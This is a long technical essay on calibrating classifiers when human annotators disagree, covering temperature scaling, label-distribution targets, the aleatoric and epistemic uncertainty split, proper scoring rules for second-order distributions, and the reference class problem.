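Suppose 75% of readers find a comment offensive and a forecaster who knows this reports a probability q. A randomly chosen reader says "offensive" 75% of the time, which puts the forecast at a distance of 1 − q from that label. The rest of the time the distance is q. The expected distance is

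0.75 × (1 − q) + 0.25 × q = 0.75 − 0.5q

The expected distance keeps falling as the reported probability q rises. It is 0.375 for an honest report of 75% and 0.25 for a report of 100%. With more than two possible labels, the expected distance is 1 − Σ π_k f_k, where π_k is the share of people who choose label k and f_k is the probability the model gives it. This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label. So a developer who trained a model to minimise this distance on single labels would train it to overstate the probability of the most common label. Squared error doesn't have this flaw. In the same example, it averages 0.1875 for a report of 75% and 0.25 for a report of 100%.

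More votes per input reduce the problem. When a forecaster is scored against the share from several votes, the best report is the median of the shares those votes could produce. For the comment above, that is 67% with three votes, 80% with five and 75% with a hundred. With two labels and 100 votes, the best report is always within a percentage point of the true share. The problem therefore doesn't undermine Baan and colleagues' results on ChaosNLI, but the measure would be misleading on an ordinary dataset.

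Small panels also make the target unreliable. The table assumes an input on which people are split 50 to 50. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the vote share, and the last column gives the average distance a forecaster would get for reporting the true 50%.

| Votes | Standard error of the share | Average distance of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.50 |
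| 5 | 22 points | 0.19 |
| 20 | 11 points | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.04 |

With five votes, a forecaster who knew the split perfectly would score 0.19 on such inputs, not much better than RoBERTa's 0.22 on ChaosNLI. All five votes would agree about 6% of the time, making it look as if nobody disagreed about the input.

### Temperature scaling on majority labels

Tao and colleagues accept that the split is the right target, but they keep ECE and change the labels. For each input, they draw one label at random from people's votes. They then compute the ECE against the drawn labels and average the result over 100 rounds. On the 100 comments that divide readers 75 to 25, about 75 of the drawn labels would match the classifier's top label in each round, so the classifier that reports 75% would have no calibration error apart from sampling noise.

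This sampled-label ECE needs fewer votes than the distance, but it is a weaker test because it still averages over groups of inputs.

Tao and colleagues use it to examine what goes wrong when developers fit a temperature to majority labels. Take a set of comments that readers call offensive by 70 to 30, and a model that gives "offensive" 90% on each. Every one of these comments has the majority label "offensive", so the penalty is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for "offensive". It shrinks all the way to p = 100%, and these comments always favour a lower temperature. The only counterweight comes from inputs where the model's top label is not the majority label. Scored against the votes, the penalty for each comment is

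−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 70%. Getting from 90% to 70% takes a temperature of about 2.6. Under simplifying assumptions, Tao and colleagues prove the general result. If a model's confidence in the majority label is already higher than that label's share of the votes, fitting to majority labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to the votes, and so leaves the model overconfident about people. On one set of photographs the two temperatures were 2.03 and 3.18.

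They demonstrate the effect with artificial data. The points fall into three clusters, two of which have undisputed labels. In the middle cluster, 70% of labels are of one class and 30% of another, so the majority label is always the same. After training on majority labels, a small network had an ECE of 3.25% on majority labels and 6.26% on sampled labels. Temperature scaling reduced the first figure to 1.11% but raised the second to 9.64%, so a developer who looked only at majority labels would have thought the correction had worked.

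The size of the error makes sense. If the clusters are equally large, a network that gives every majority label a probability of 1 is overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, so its ECE is 10%. Two other standard corrections produced similar ECEs, 9.70% and 9.65%.

Tao and colleagues found a less dramatic result on four real benchmarks, using two networks on each. CIFAR-10H consists of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and they took the SNLI and MNLI items from ChaosNLI. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions, but neither has public records of how individual dermatologists read each image. Tao and colleagues therefore simulated nine annotators for ISIC and five for DermaMNIST, using published rates of agreement among clinicians. On ISIC, the simulated disagreement depends only on the consensus diagnosis, so the annotators are no more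 likely to disagree about a blurred melanoma than about a textbook one. The table gives the sampled-label ECE for one network on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | No correction | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from all votes | Temperature from one random label per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
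| ISIC 2019 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% |
| DermaMNIST | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% |

Temperature scaling on majority labels helped in all eight settings, unlike in the artificial example. The artificial network was underconfident when judged against majority labels, so scaling sharpened its forecasts (the temperature was 0.62). The benchmark networks began so overconfident that scaling on majority labels flattened their forecasts, though not enough to match how people's labels divided.

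Neither a bigger calibration set nor a more flexible correction with many adjustable parameters fixed this. The flexible method did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight settings when fitted to majority labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted it to the votes instead, it beat plain temperature scaling in all eight, which is good evidence that the choice of target caused the problem.

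They also offer a correction for developers who have only majority labels. It uses the model's average shortfall from full confidence in those labels as an estimate of how much people disagree. If the model gives the majority label 80% on average, the method spreads the other 20% evenly over all the labels and fits the temperature to the resulting distribution. This reduced the error by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The smallest gain came on ISIC with a network whose confidence was a poor guide to the simulated disagreement. The remedy is strange because a model may be uncertain for reasons other than disagreement among people.

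### Why one random label is enough

In the last column of the table, one label per input did about as well as the full set of votes, within 0.6 percentage points in all eight settings. This looks too good, because a single label reveals almost nothing about how people's labels for that input divide.

It works because the correction estimates only one number, the temperature, from the whole dataset. When a label Y is drawn at random from the votes, the expected penalty is

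E[−ln f_Y(x)] = −Σ_k π_k(x) ln f_k(x)

and the right-hand side is exactly the penalty against the full split. Each label is a noisy substitute, but the noise averages out. Over 1,000 comments that each divide readers 70 to 30, about 700 of the random labels will be the majority one, give or take 15. That is plenty for choosing a temperature. In repeated runs on CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues got an average temperature of 3.17 from one label per photograph and 3.18 from all the votes.

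This works only because the logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule. The same shortcut with the total variation distance would push forecasts towards 100%, as in the calculation above. The label also has to come from a randomly chosen labeller, so a dataset that publishes only the majority label lacks the information the method needs.

The shortcut can't distinguish comments that each divide readers 70 to 30 from a mixture of comments that readers label unanimously. Telling them apart requires at least two labels for the same comment.

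### Whether the disagreement is real

Matching how people's labels divide is not always a good goal, because some minority labels are mistakes and the classifier would reproduce them.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for a way to tell raters' mistakes from real differences in judgment. They asked about 50 people per pair of sentences to mark on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If people were making random errors around one right answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump. So for each pair they set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten.

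The ratings for about 20% of the pairs had a substantial second peak, and including the extra peaks usually helped predict held-out ratings. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs, however, showed a consensus around one answer.

To test whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave too much out, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. Raters disagreed more when they saw more context, with a variance in ratings of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory, because long passages are also harder work and tired raters are less consistent.

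ChaosNLI supports the same conclusion, since two separate groups of 100 people produced very similar splits. It also gives an idea of how often people slip. Nie and colleagues made workers pass a test, mixed in items with a nearly unanimous known answer, and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. The remaining workers were right about 92% of the time on those clear items. An 8% error rate could make a unanimous item look like a 92 to 8 split, so small minorities in ChaosNLI are weak evidence of real disagreement, but it could not produce a 50 to 50 split.

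Repeating the poll can miss errors, because a second group can share the first group's misreading, just as most people get the capital of Pennsylvania wrong. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead had four annotators label 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by it.

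In one item, the text gives a newspaper price of 5 or 6 cents per piece, and the statement is that the price can be as much as $5. The four annotators together used all three labels. Only "neutral" remained, because the annotators who chose the other two labels rejected their own reasons on second reading.

| | Different labels over the 500 items | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 878 | 1.76 |
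| Still backed by someone who gave them | 749 | 1.50 |
| Backed by at least two of the other three annotators | 642 | 1.28 |

The annotators withdrew about one in seven of the original labels, but a good deal of variation remained. They had read each other's reasons before judging, so some may have been talked out of a defensible answer, which would make the error count too high.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgments to find the sources of disagreement. If every item has one true label and some items are just hard, whether a person accepts a label should depend mainly on the item. If people hold different but stable interpretations, it should depend on who gave the label and on the particular pairing of that person with the person judging it. The estimated variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for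 the pairing and 0.02 for the person who gave the label. They conclude that stable individual interpretations describe the data better than a single truth does.

That conclusion seems stronger than the numbers support. By Chew and colleagues' own criterion, individual interpretations should make the variances for labellers and for pairs much larger than the variance for items, but both are smaller. The large figure for judges may mean only that some people are stricter than others. There were also only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues call the result evidence towards real variation, not proof of it. A more persuasive finding is that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones, and people who disagree on a contested item mostly still think they were right.

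This evidence suggests that annotators' votes in language tasks split mostly because people interpret the text differently, and partly because some answers are mistakes. Collecting more votes won't remove the error, because the same proportion of answers will be careless. A model that matched ChaosNLI's vote shares exactly would predict the next annotator's label very well, but it would be a slightly less reliable guide to which interpretations are defensible. The vote shares would also change with a different population of annotators.

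### No number left for ignorance

The main objection to this view is that the probabilities can't also show how uncertain the classifier is about the way labels divide. With two labels, there is only one free probability. If 50% for an X-ray means that doctors would split evenly, the classifier gives the same 50% whether that estimate is well founded or a guess.

Work that takes this view tends not to address whether a model's probabilities express its own uncertainty. Khurana and colleagues, who train models to predict how votes on hate speech divide, state in a footnote that they do not consider how confident a model is in the distribution it predicts.

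A defender can answer that the ignorance is still measurable. A forecast of 0.5 is at distance zero from the votes if doctors are evenly split, and at distance 0.5 if they would all say yes. On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa's forecasts after scaling were off by 22 percentage points on average, and anyone with the votes can also identify the ones that were badly off. Baan and colleagues count this as a major advantage over ECE, which doesn't measure the error of individual forecasts.

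But the votes are available only for test items. When a new scan arrives, the hospital has no votes to compare the 50% with. Khurana and colleagues propose a method, Crowd-Calibrator, that instead uses a second model to predict how people would divide. The system withholds its answer if the first model's probabilities are far from the predicted split. On natural language inference, this worked better than the alternatives they tried, including a simple confidence threshold, and on hate speech it was competitive with them.

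However, the second model has the same limitation as the first. It outputs a split without indicating how uncertain its estimate is, and it takes its input from the first model's last layer, so it can't use a distinction that the first model has lost. If neither model can distinguish a scan that would get a unanimous yes from one that would get a unanimous no, both may output 50%. The distance between the two outputs is then zero, so the system gives the answer. Khurana and colleagues also tried a version that withholds answers when the first model's probabilities are spread out. That version would withhold this 50%, but it would also withhold a 50% that matched the doctors' split exactly.

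The hospital could measure the distance directly by showing the new scan to a hundred doctors, but then it would know the split and no longer need the forecast.

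## The view that ignorance needs a distribution over distributions

Hüllermeier and Waegeman think the X-ray classifier's 50% is a problem because a single distribution can express only one set of odds. The usual remedy is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over possible label distributions. The classifier then assigns a probability to each possible value of π, the unknown share of doctors who would say "cast". If it has learned that doctors split evenly on scans like this one, it puts all its probability on π = 0.5. If it has learned that doctors always agree on such scans, but not which answer they would give here, it puts half its probability on π = 0 and half on π = 1. The average of π is 0.5 in both cases.

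In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) call an ordinary classifier's uncertainty "purely aleatoric" because the classifier relies on one model and one distribution. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) trace this to training, which selects one model and discards the other candidates. The output therefore can't show how much the discarded models' predictions would have differed from it.

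*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) accordingly sets epistemic uncertainty to zero for a model that predicts a single distribution, meaning only that the model's output represents no such uncertainty.

### Weight and resilience

The idea that a probability leaves something out is older than machine learning. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that a state of belief takes two numbers to express, a probability and the amount of knowledge behind it. John Maynard Keynes called the second quantity the weight of the evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He argued that new relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds weight.

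Keynes's example uses urns of black and white balls. If you know that half the balls in an urn are white, the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2. If you know nothing about the proportions, Keynes would still put the probability at 1/2, but with less weight of evidence. He found it hard to say how this weight should affect a decision.

Brian Skyrms developed a related idea, resilience, in *Causal Necessity* (1980) and earlier work. A probability is resilient if learning more would hardly change it. Skyrms measured this as 1 minus the largest change that learning facts from a specified list could cause. Unlike weight, which concerns the evidence someone already has, resilience concerns the effect of further evidence.

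Suppose doctors vote yes or no on a scan, and π is the share of all doctors who would say yes. Before seeing any votes, a forecaster considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, after s yes votes out of n, the probability that the next doctor says yes is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 after one yes in two votes, and also after 50 in 100. One more yes vote raises the first prediction to 3/5, or 0.6, but the second only to 52/103, or about 0.505.

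| | 1 yes in 2 votes | 50 yes in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the next doctor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction after one more yes | 0.600 | 0.505 |
| Resilience to one more vote | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Standard deviation of the belief about π | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are closely related. For any second-order distribution, the probability of a yes from the next doctor, given a yes from this one, is the average of π² divided by the average of π. This works out as

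new prediction = mean + variance / mean

With one yes in two votes, the variance is 0.05 and the mean is 0.5, so another yes raises the prediction by 0.1. If all the belief is on a single value of π, the variance is zero and another vote changes nothing. The spread of a second-order distribution therefore determines how far one more label would move the prediction.

Spread doesn't exactly measure a lack of weight, though, because more evidence can make a forecaster less sure of π. Suppose eight doctors have all said no. The predicted chance that a ninth will say yes is 10%, and the standard deviation of the belief about π is 9 percentage points. If the ninth says yes, the prediction for a tenth rises to 18% and the standard deviation to 11 points.

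### Splitting the entropy

Researchers usually want to reduce a second-order distribution to two numbers, one for ambiguity and one for ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) describe the most common method and then criticise it. The method uses entropy, H, with logarithms to base 2, so an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit.

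Write π_k for the share of doctors who would give label k, and π̄_k for the average of π_k under the model's belief. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average distribution, H(π̄). Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the candidates, E[H(π)], because someone who knew π would still face H(π). Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

H(π̄) − E[H(π)] = E[Σ_k π_k log₂ π_k] − Σ_k π̄_k log₂ π̄_k

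Since π̄_k is the average of π_k, the last sum equals E[Σ_k π_k log₂ π̄_k], and the difference becomes

E[Σ_k π_k log₂(π_k / π̄_k)]

This is the average divergence of the candidates from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the belief is on one candidate. It is also the mutual information between the label and the label distribution π, which is the average number of bits by which learning π would reduce uncertainty about the next label.

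Here are three beliefs about the X-ray, all with a mean of 0.5.

| Belief about the share who would say "cast" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half on 0.2, half on 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, a share of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.72 bits. A share of 0.8 has the same entropy, so the average is 0.72 bits and the remaining 0.28 bits are epistemic. The top and bottom rows are the two X-ray cases that a single 50% can't distinguish. The formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.16 bits after one yes in two votes and 0.007 bits after 50 in 100.

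*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) explains the split in terms of prediction penalties. Total uncertainty is the expected penalty for the model's best current forecast. Epistemic uncertainty is the expected reduction in that penalty if the model were given the true distribution before forecasting. The logarithmic penalty gives the entropy split, but other proper scoring rules work too. Under squared error, the total for "cast" is 0.25 in all three rows, and the epistemic part is the variance of π, which is 0, 0.09 and 0.25 respectively.

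Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, connect the two versions. When the candidates lie close together, mutual information is approximately

½ Σ_k variance(π_k) / π̄_k

in natural units, where one unit is about 1.44 bits. For the belief split between 0.2 and 0.8, this gives 0.26 bits, close to the exact 0.28. Each term is half the amount by which one more label k would raise that label's predicted probability, so this standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is approximately a measure of low resilience.

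The separate terms also show which labels are in doubt. Mutual information can be the same whether a model is uncertain between two harmless diagnoses or between a harmless and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens tested this on photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, where the model could refer doubtful cases to a specialist. When they chose referrals using the terms for the dangerous grades, their overall measure of missed dangerous cases was about a third lower than with mutual information.

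All these numbers describe the model's belief, which may be wrong. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show this by scoring the real label distribution against labels drawn from the model's own belief. The average penalty has three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, and a bias term for the distance between the model's average prediction and the real distribution. A model can compute the two uncertainties from its own output, but computing the bias requires knowing the real distribution. If a model puts all its belief on 0.5 and every doctor would say yes, its epistemic uncertainty is zero and the whole error is bias.

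### How models produce such beliefs

The forecaster who counts votes uses Bayesian inference on a single unknown number. A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to all its adjustable weights. It starts with a prior probability for each setting of the weights, multiplies it by the probability that this setting assigns to the training labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled values are the posterior probabilities. Each setting outputs its own distribution for a new scan, and that distribution counts in proportion to the setting's posterior probability.

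A network has too many possible settings to do this exactly, so researchers use a sample of them. Some fit a simple bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and draw from it. Others use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it processes an image. Toure and Stephens ran each eye photograph through their network thirty times, with the weights drawn from an approximate posterior.

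An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and counts their outputs equally. Suppose five networks give "cast" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The average is 50%, the average entropy is 0.68 bits, and the epistemic part is 0.32 bits. If all five networks output 50%, the epistemic part is zero. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members because training takes so much computation, which makes the sample coarse. The members also learn from the same data, so they can share a mistake, as doctors can.

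Alamri and colleagues point out that the meaning of this disagreement depends on what the user deploys. If a hospital is going to pick one of the five networks, the 0.32 bits reflect doubt about which one to pick. If it always uses their average, it has a single predictor that outputs 50%, and the 0.32 bits become part of that predictor's aleatoric uncertainty.

Evidential networks output the second-order distribution directly. With two labels, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution over the possible values of π. The mean is a/(a + b), and larger numbers make the distribution narrower. For someone who started from a uniform prior, an output of (2, 2) expresses their belief after seeing one yes in two votes, and (51, 51) expresses it after 50 in 100. With more labels, the network outputs one number for each, and the distribution becomes a Dirichlet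 distribution. This takes only one pass through one network, but developers need a way to train the network so that the width of the distribution reflects what it has learned.

### The dispute over the two-point belief

Mutual information is highest for the belief that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Whether that makes sense is controversial. Wimmer and colleagues compare this two-point belief with a uniform belief, under which every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The uniform belief has 1 bit of total uncertainty, 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. The belief split between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same figures to two decimals.

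Wimmer and colleagues find this implausible. People often use a uniform belief to represent complete ignorance before seeing any data, so Wimmer and colleagues would expect nearly all of its uncertainty to be epistemic. A model with the two-point belief has already learned that the doctors agree and has only two candidates left, yet mutual information gives it the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates better than it measures ignorance.

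They also list axioms that a good measure should satisfy. Two of them are that epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the uniform belief and that it should not fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* presents the dispute as a conflict between two schools, and claims that these axioms force the epistemic uncertainty of the two-point belief to be close to zero.

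The axioms instead require the uniform and two-point beliefs to have equal epistemic uncertainty. If each share π in the uniform belief is replaced by 1 with probability π and by 0 otherwise, the average stays the same at every step and the result is the two-point belief. The two-point belief is therefore a spread-out version of the uniform one, so the spreading axiom requires its epistemic uncertainty to be at least as high. Since the uniform belief is supposed to have the highest value, the two must tie. Wimmer and colleagues also give a strict version of the axiom, in which spreading must raise epistemic uncertainty. No measure can satisfy that version and also give the uniform belief the highest value.

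They also claim that mutual information can violate the spreading axiom, but their example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5. If the mean stays fixed, spreading a belief always lowers the average entropy and so raises mutual information. Sale and colleagues proved in 2024 that a closely related measure, which splits the entropy for each label separately and adds up the results, satisfies the strict version of the axiom. With two labels, that measure is twice the mutual information.

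The case for a low value therefore depends on the intuition about counting candidates. Suppose π can take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, ..., 1. A uniform belief over them has an entropy of 3.5 bits, while the two-point belief has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the ranking Wimmer and colleagues want. But a belief split evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 also has an entropy of 1 bit, although learning which value is right would hardly change a forecast. The mutual information for that belief is less than 0.01 bits.

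Two of Wimmer's co-authors, Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier, soon changed the requirement. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) consider beliefs under which the outcome is fixed but unknown, so that all the uncertainty is epistemic. They say that, of these beliefs, the one split evenly between the possible outcomes should have the most epistemic uncertainty. They keep the uniform belief as the maximum only for total uncertainty. By 2024, Sale and colleagues were calling the original axiom controversial.

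Alamri and colleagues would settle such questions without axioms, by having the researcher choose a strictly proper scoring rule and derive the measures of uncertainty from it. Under any such rule, learning the true distribution reduces expected loss more when the candidates are more spread out around the same mean, so the two-point belief always ranks above the uniform one.

This ranking suits a hospital that is deciding whether to ask a doctor. Under the two-point belief, one answer moves the forecast from 50% to 0% or 100%. Under the uniform belief, a yes moves it only to 67%. If the hospital instead wants to know how much the model has learned about π, mutual information can be misleading, because the uniform belief scores only 0.28 bits, which looks like little ignorance even though the model has learned nothing.

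The other 0.72 bits may be even more misleading. They are an average over everything the model considers possible, so they don't show that the scan is ambiguous, and its real entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to justify adding the two parts. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum on the same scale, as one might expect of an untrained model, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, however ambiguous the scans are. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower limit on the real ambiguity. When they trained networks on growing numbers of small photographs, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although extra training data can't make a photograph less ambiguous. Other researchers have found that the two estimates are strongly correlated in practice, and some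 critics think the split mixes several different quantities.

Researchers also disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should depend on a belief's mean. Wimmer and colleagues say that it should stay the same when a belief moves along the scale without changing shape. Mutual information does change, from 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 to 0.068 bits for one spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, while variance is the same for both. Toure and Stephens prefer a measure that depends on the mean, because the variance for a label with an average probability of 1% can't exceed about 0.01, however much the candidates disagree. A measure based on variance alone could therefore hide serious doubt about a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

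Some researchers trace the problem to representing ignorance with probabilities at all. A uniform second-order distribution is the right belief for someone who knows that every value of π is equally common among such scans, but people also use it for someone who has no idea what π is. Wimmer and colleagues mention proposals to replace it with richer representations, such as a credal set, which is a set of possible distributions with no probabilities attached to them. A model that has learned nothing about π would output every share from 0 to 1, which is clearer than a uniform belief. But Hofman and colleagues' definition requires a credal set to be convex, so it must include every distribution between its members. A set containing only 0 and 1 must therefore expand to the whole range, and a model that has learned only that the doctors agree gives the same output as one that has learned nothing.

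### Why single labels cannot reward honest doubt

Ordinary classifiers learn to output reasonable probabilities because they are trained with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Evidential networks need a similar rule for second-order distributions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the rules in use at the time did not reward faithful reports of uncertainty, and Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argued that the problem is general.

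1. A model believes the second-order distribution Q but reports R, and receives the penalty L(R, k) if the label turns out to be k.
2. Its expected penalty is E_Q[Σ_k π_k L(R, k)] = Σ_k E_Q[π_k] L(R, k) = Σ_k π̄_k L(R, k).
3. Only the mean of Q remains, so two beliefs with the same mean give every report the same expected penalty, and no rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both.

The second line works because the penalty depends on the report and the label, but not on π. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for L, so a more ingenious one won't help. One model might put all its belief on 0.5, and another might put half on 0 and half on 1. Both expect the next label to be "cast" with probability 0.5, so any report that minimises the expected penalty for one also minimises it for the other.

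A rule can still avoid penalizing an honest report if it scores only the report's mean, for example by squared error. The honest report then does as well as any other, but so does every dishonest report with the same mean. Bengs and colleagues (2023) conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper rule for second-order distributions, meaning a rule under which only the honest report scores best. They explain that the model reports a distribution over distributions, while the data contain only labels. To score the report properly, one would want to observe label distributions.

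Many evidential networks use rules that actively discourage honest doubt. A common design draws a value of π from the reported distribution, scores it against the label, and averages the result over all such draws. With squared error, this average is

(mean − label)² + variance

so any spread in the report adds to the penalty. Suppose a forecaster has seen one yes in two votes. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, but a report that puts everything on 0.5 has one of only 0.25. Bengs and colleagues work through a similar case in 2022, in which a model estimates the bias of a coin. Under an averaged rule of this kind, it does best to claim complete certainty about the bias, however few tosses it has seen.

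Developers often try to counter this by adding a term that penalises reports for being far from the uniform belief. They multiply it by a constant, λ, to set its strength. If the main penalty is logarithmic and all the labels belong to one scan, there is an exact formula for the best report. When a fraction s of the labels are "cast", the best report is a beta distribution with

a = 1 + s/λ and b = 1 + (1 − s)/λ

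It does not depend on the number of labels. If half the labels are "cast", a λ of 0.5 gives (2, 2), which is the belief after one yes in two votes. A λ of 0.01 gives (51, 51), the belief after 50 yeses in 100 votes. The developer gets the same distribution with two labels as with a million, so its spread reflects the chosen λ and not the amount of evidence. Bengs and colleagues warned more generally in 2022 that a training rule may impose uncertainty on a model instead of revealing the model's own.

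Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of labels would give exactly the Bayesian answer. That works for repeated votes on one scan, but for a new scan nobody knows how many of the training labels are relevant.

This argument concerns the incentives in training, so a network might still produce useful numbers for other reasons, but the results so far are not encouraging. Hofman and colleagues compared methods for deciding which predictions to withhold on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two evidential methods did consistently worse than a single ordinary network.

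### What remains open to Bayesian methods

Bengs and colleagues show that a penalty alone can't train a model on single labels to report its own doubt faithfully, but this doesn't rule out second-order distributions. A Bayesian model calculates its belief from a prior and the data, so it doesn't need a rule that rewards it for reporting that belief. Both papers conclude that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian. The argument against relying on a penalty also assumes one label per input. A rule that scores a second-order distribution against two labels for the same scan can respond to its spread.

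How uncertain a Bayesian forecaster is depends on the prior, especially when there is little data. Suppose a forecaster's prior is what a uniform prior would become after 19 yes votes and 19 no votes. After the forecaster sees one yes and one no, another yes moves the prediction from 50% to 51%, compared with 60% under the uniform prior. After 50 yes votes in 100, the choice of prior hardly matters, and another yes moves the prediction to 50.4% instead of 50.5%.

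A learner's epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set of models under consideration. Bengs and colleagues note in 2022 that it increases when the learner is allowed to fit the data more flexibly. They say it has no true value to check the result against, because it describes the learner's state of knowledge and not the process that produces the data.

When each scan has only one label, a model has to use the labels of other scans that it treats as similar. From these it can estimate the average share of doctors who would say "cast", along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty should be large after two such scans and fairly small after a thousand.

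The average still doesn't show whether doctors split evenly on every scan or are unanimous on each, with yes and no equally common. If the scans look alike to the model, any particular sequence of 1,000 labels, one per scan, has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ under both hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, these labels don't change the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities, and neither would a million labels collected the same way.

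## The view that uncertainty needs no true distribution

The previous two views assume that each scan has a true label distribution, π(x), which a classifier may or may not have learned. Some critics doubt that π(x) exists independently of the choice of whom to ask for labels and what to ask them. Others define a model's uncertainty in terms of the decision to be made, without mentioning a true distribution.

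### One person, many risks

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next twelve months. Those twelve months happen only once, so nobody can count how often Sam dies in them. The usual estimate is the share of deaths among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. This estimate depends on which features are matched. Matching more features makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until it contains only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

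Two models that perform about equally well overall can give the same person very different probabilities. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports a comparison of two models that predict death in intensive care, applied to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. Yet their forecasts for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 percentage points in 19.1% of cases, and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they had only three in common.

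Stern also gives a toy example in which three of six patients will have a heart attack. A doctor wants to split the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have a heart attack, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. There are nine ways to do this, all equally well calibrated, but no patient is in the same group in all nine.

Dawid sees little evidence that the probability would settle on a fixed value as the list of features grows. He calls this hypothetical limit "deep" risk. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table might push the probability to 0 or 1. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks.

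Forecasts can still be good or bad relative to a body of information. Calibrated forecasters with different information can disagree about the same day's weather, as with the prediction groups described earlier. Dawid proves that if two forecasters have the same information, and both are calibrated on every group of days they can pick out using it, their forecasts must eventually converge. But this holds only in the long run, so it doesn't determine the chance of rain on any particular day. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that are calibrated in this way.

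### Whose split it is

A label distribution depends on which doctors someone chooses and the conditions under which they read the scan. Given those choices, it is the share of doctors, say the 100 at one hospital, who would answer "cast". It seems better defined than Sam's risk because many doctors can read the same scan.

Suppose 60 of the doctors work in the emergency room and 40 are surgeons, and 40% of the emergency doctors and 90% of the surgeons would order a cast. Overall, 60% would. Someone who knows only this overall rate has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about a randomly chosen doctor's answer. Someone who also learns the doctor's specialty has 0.77 bits on average, and someone who knows how each doctor would read the scan has none. All three may know everything about the scan, so the remaining uncertainty depends on what they know about the doctors.

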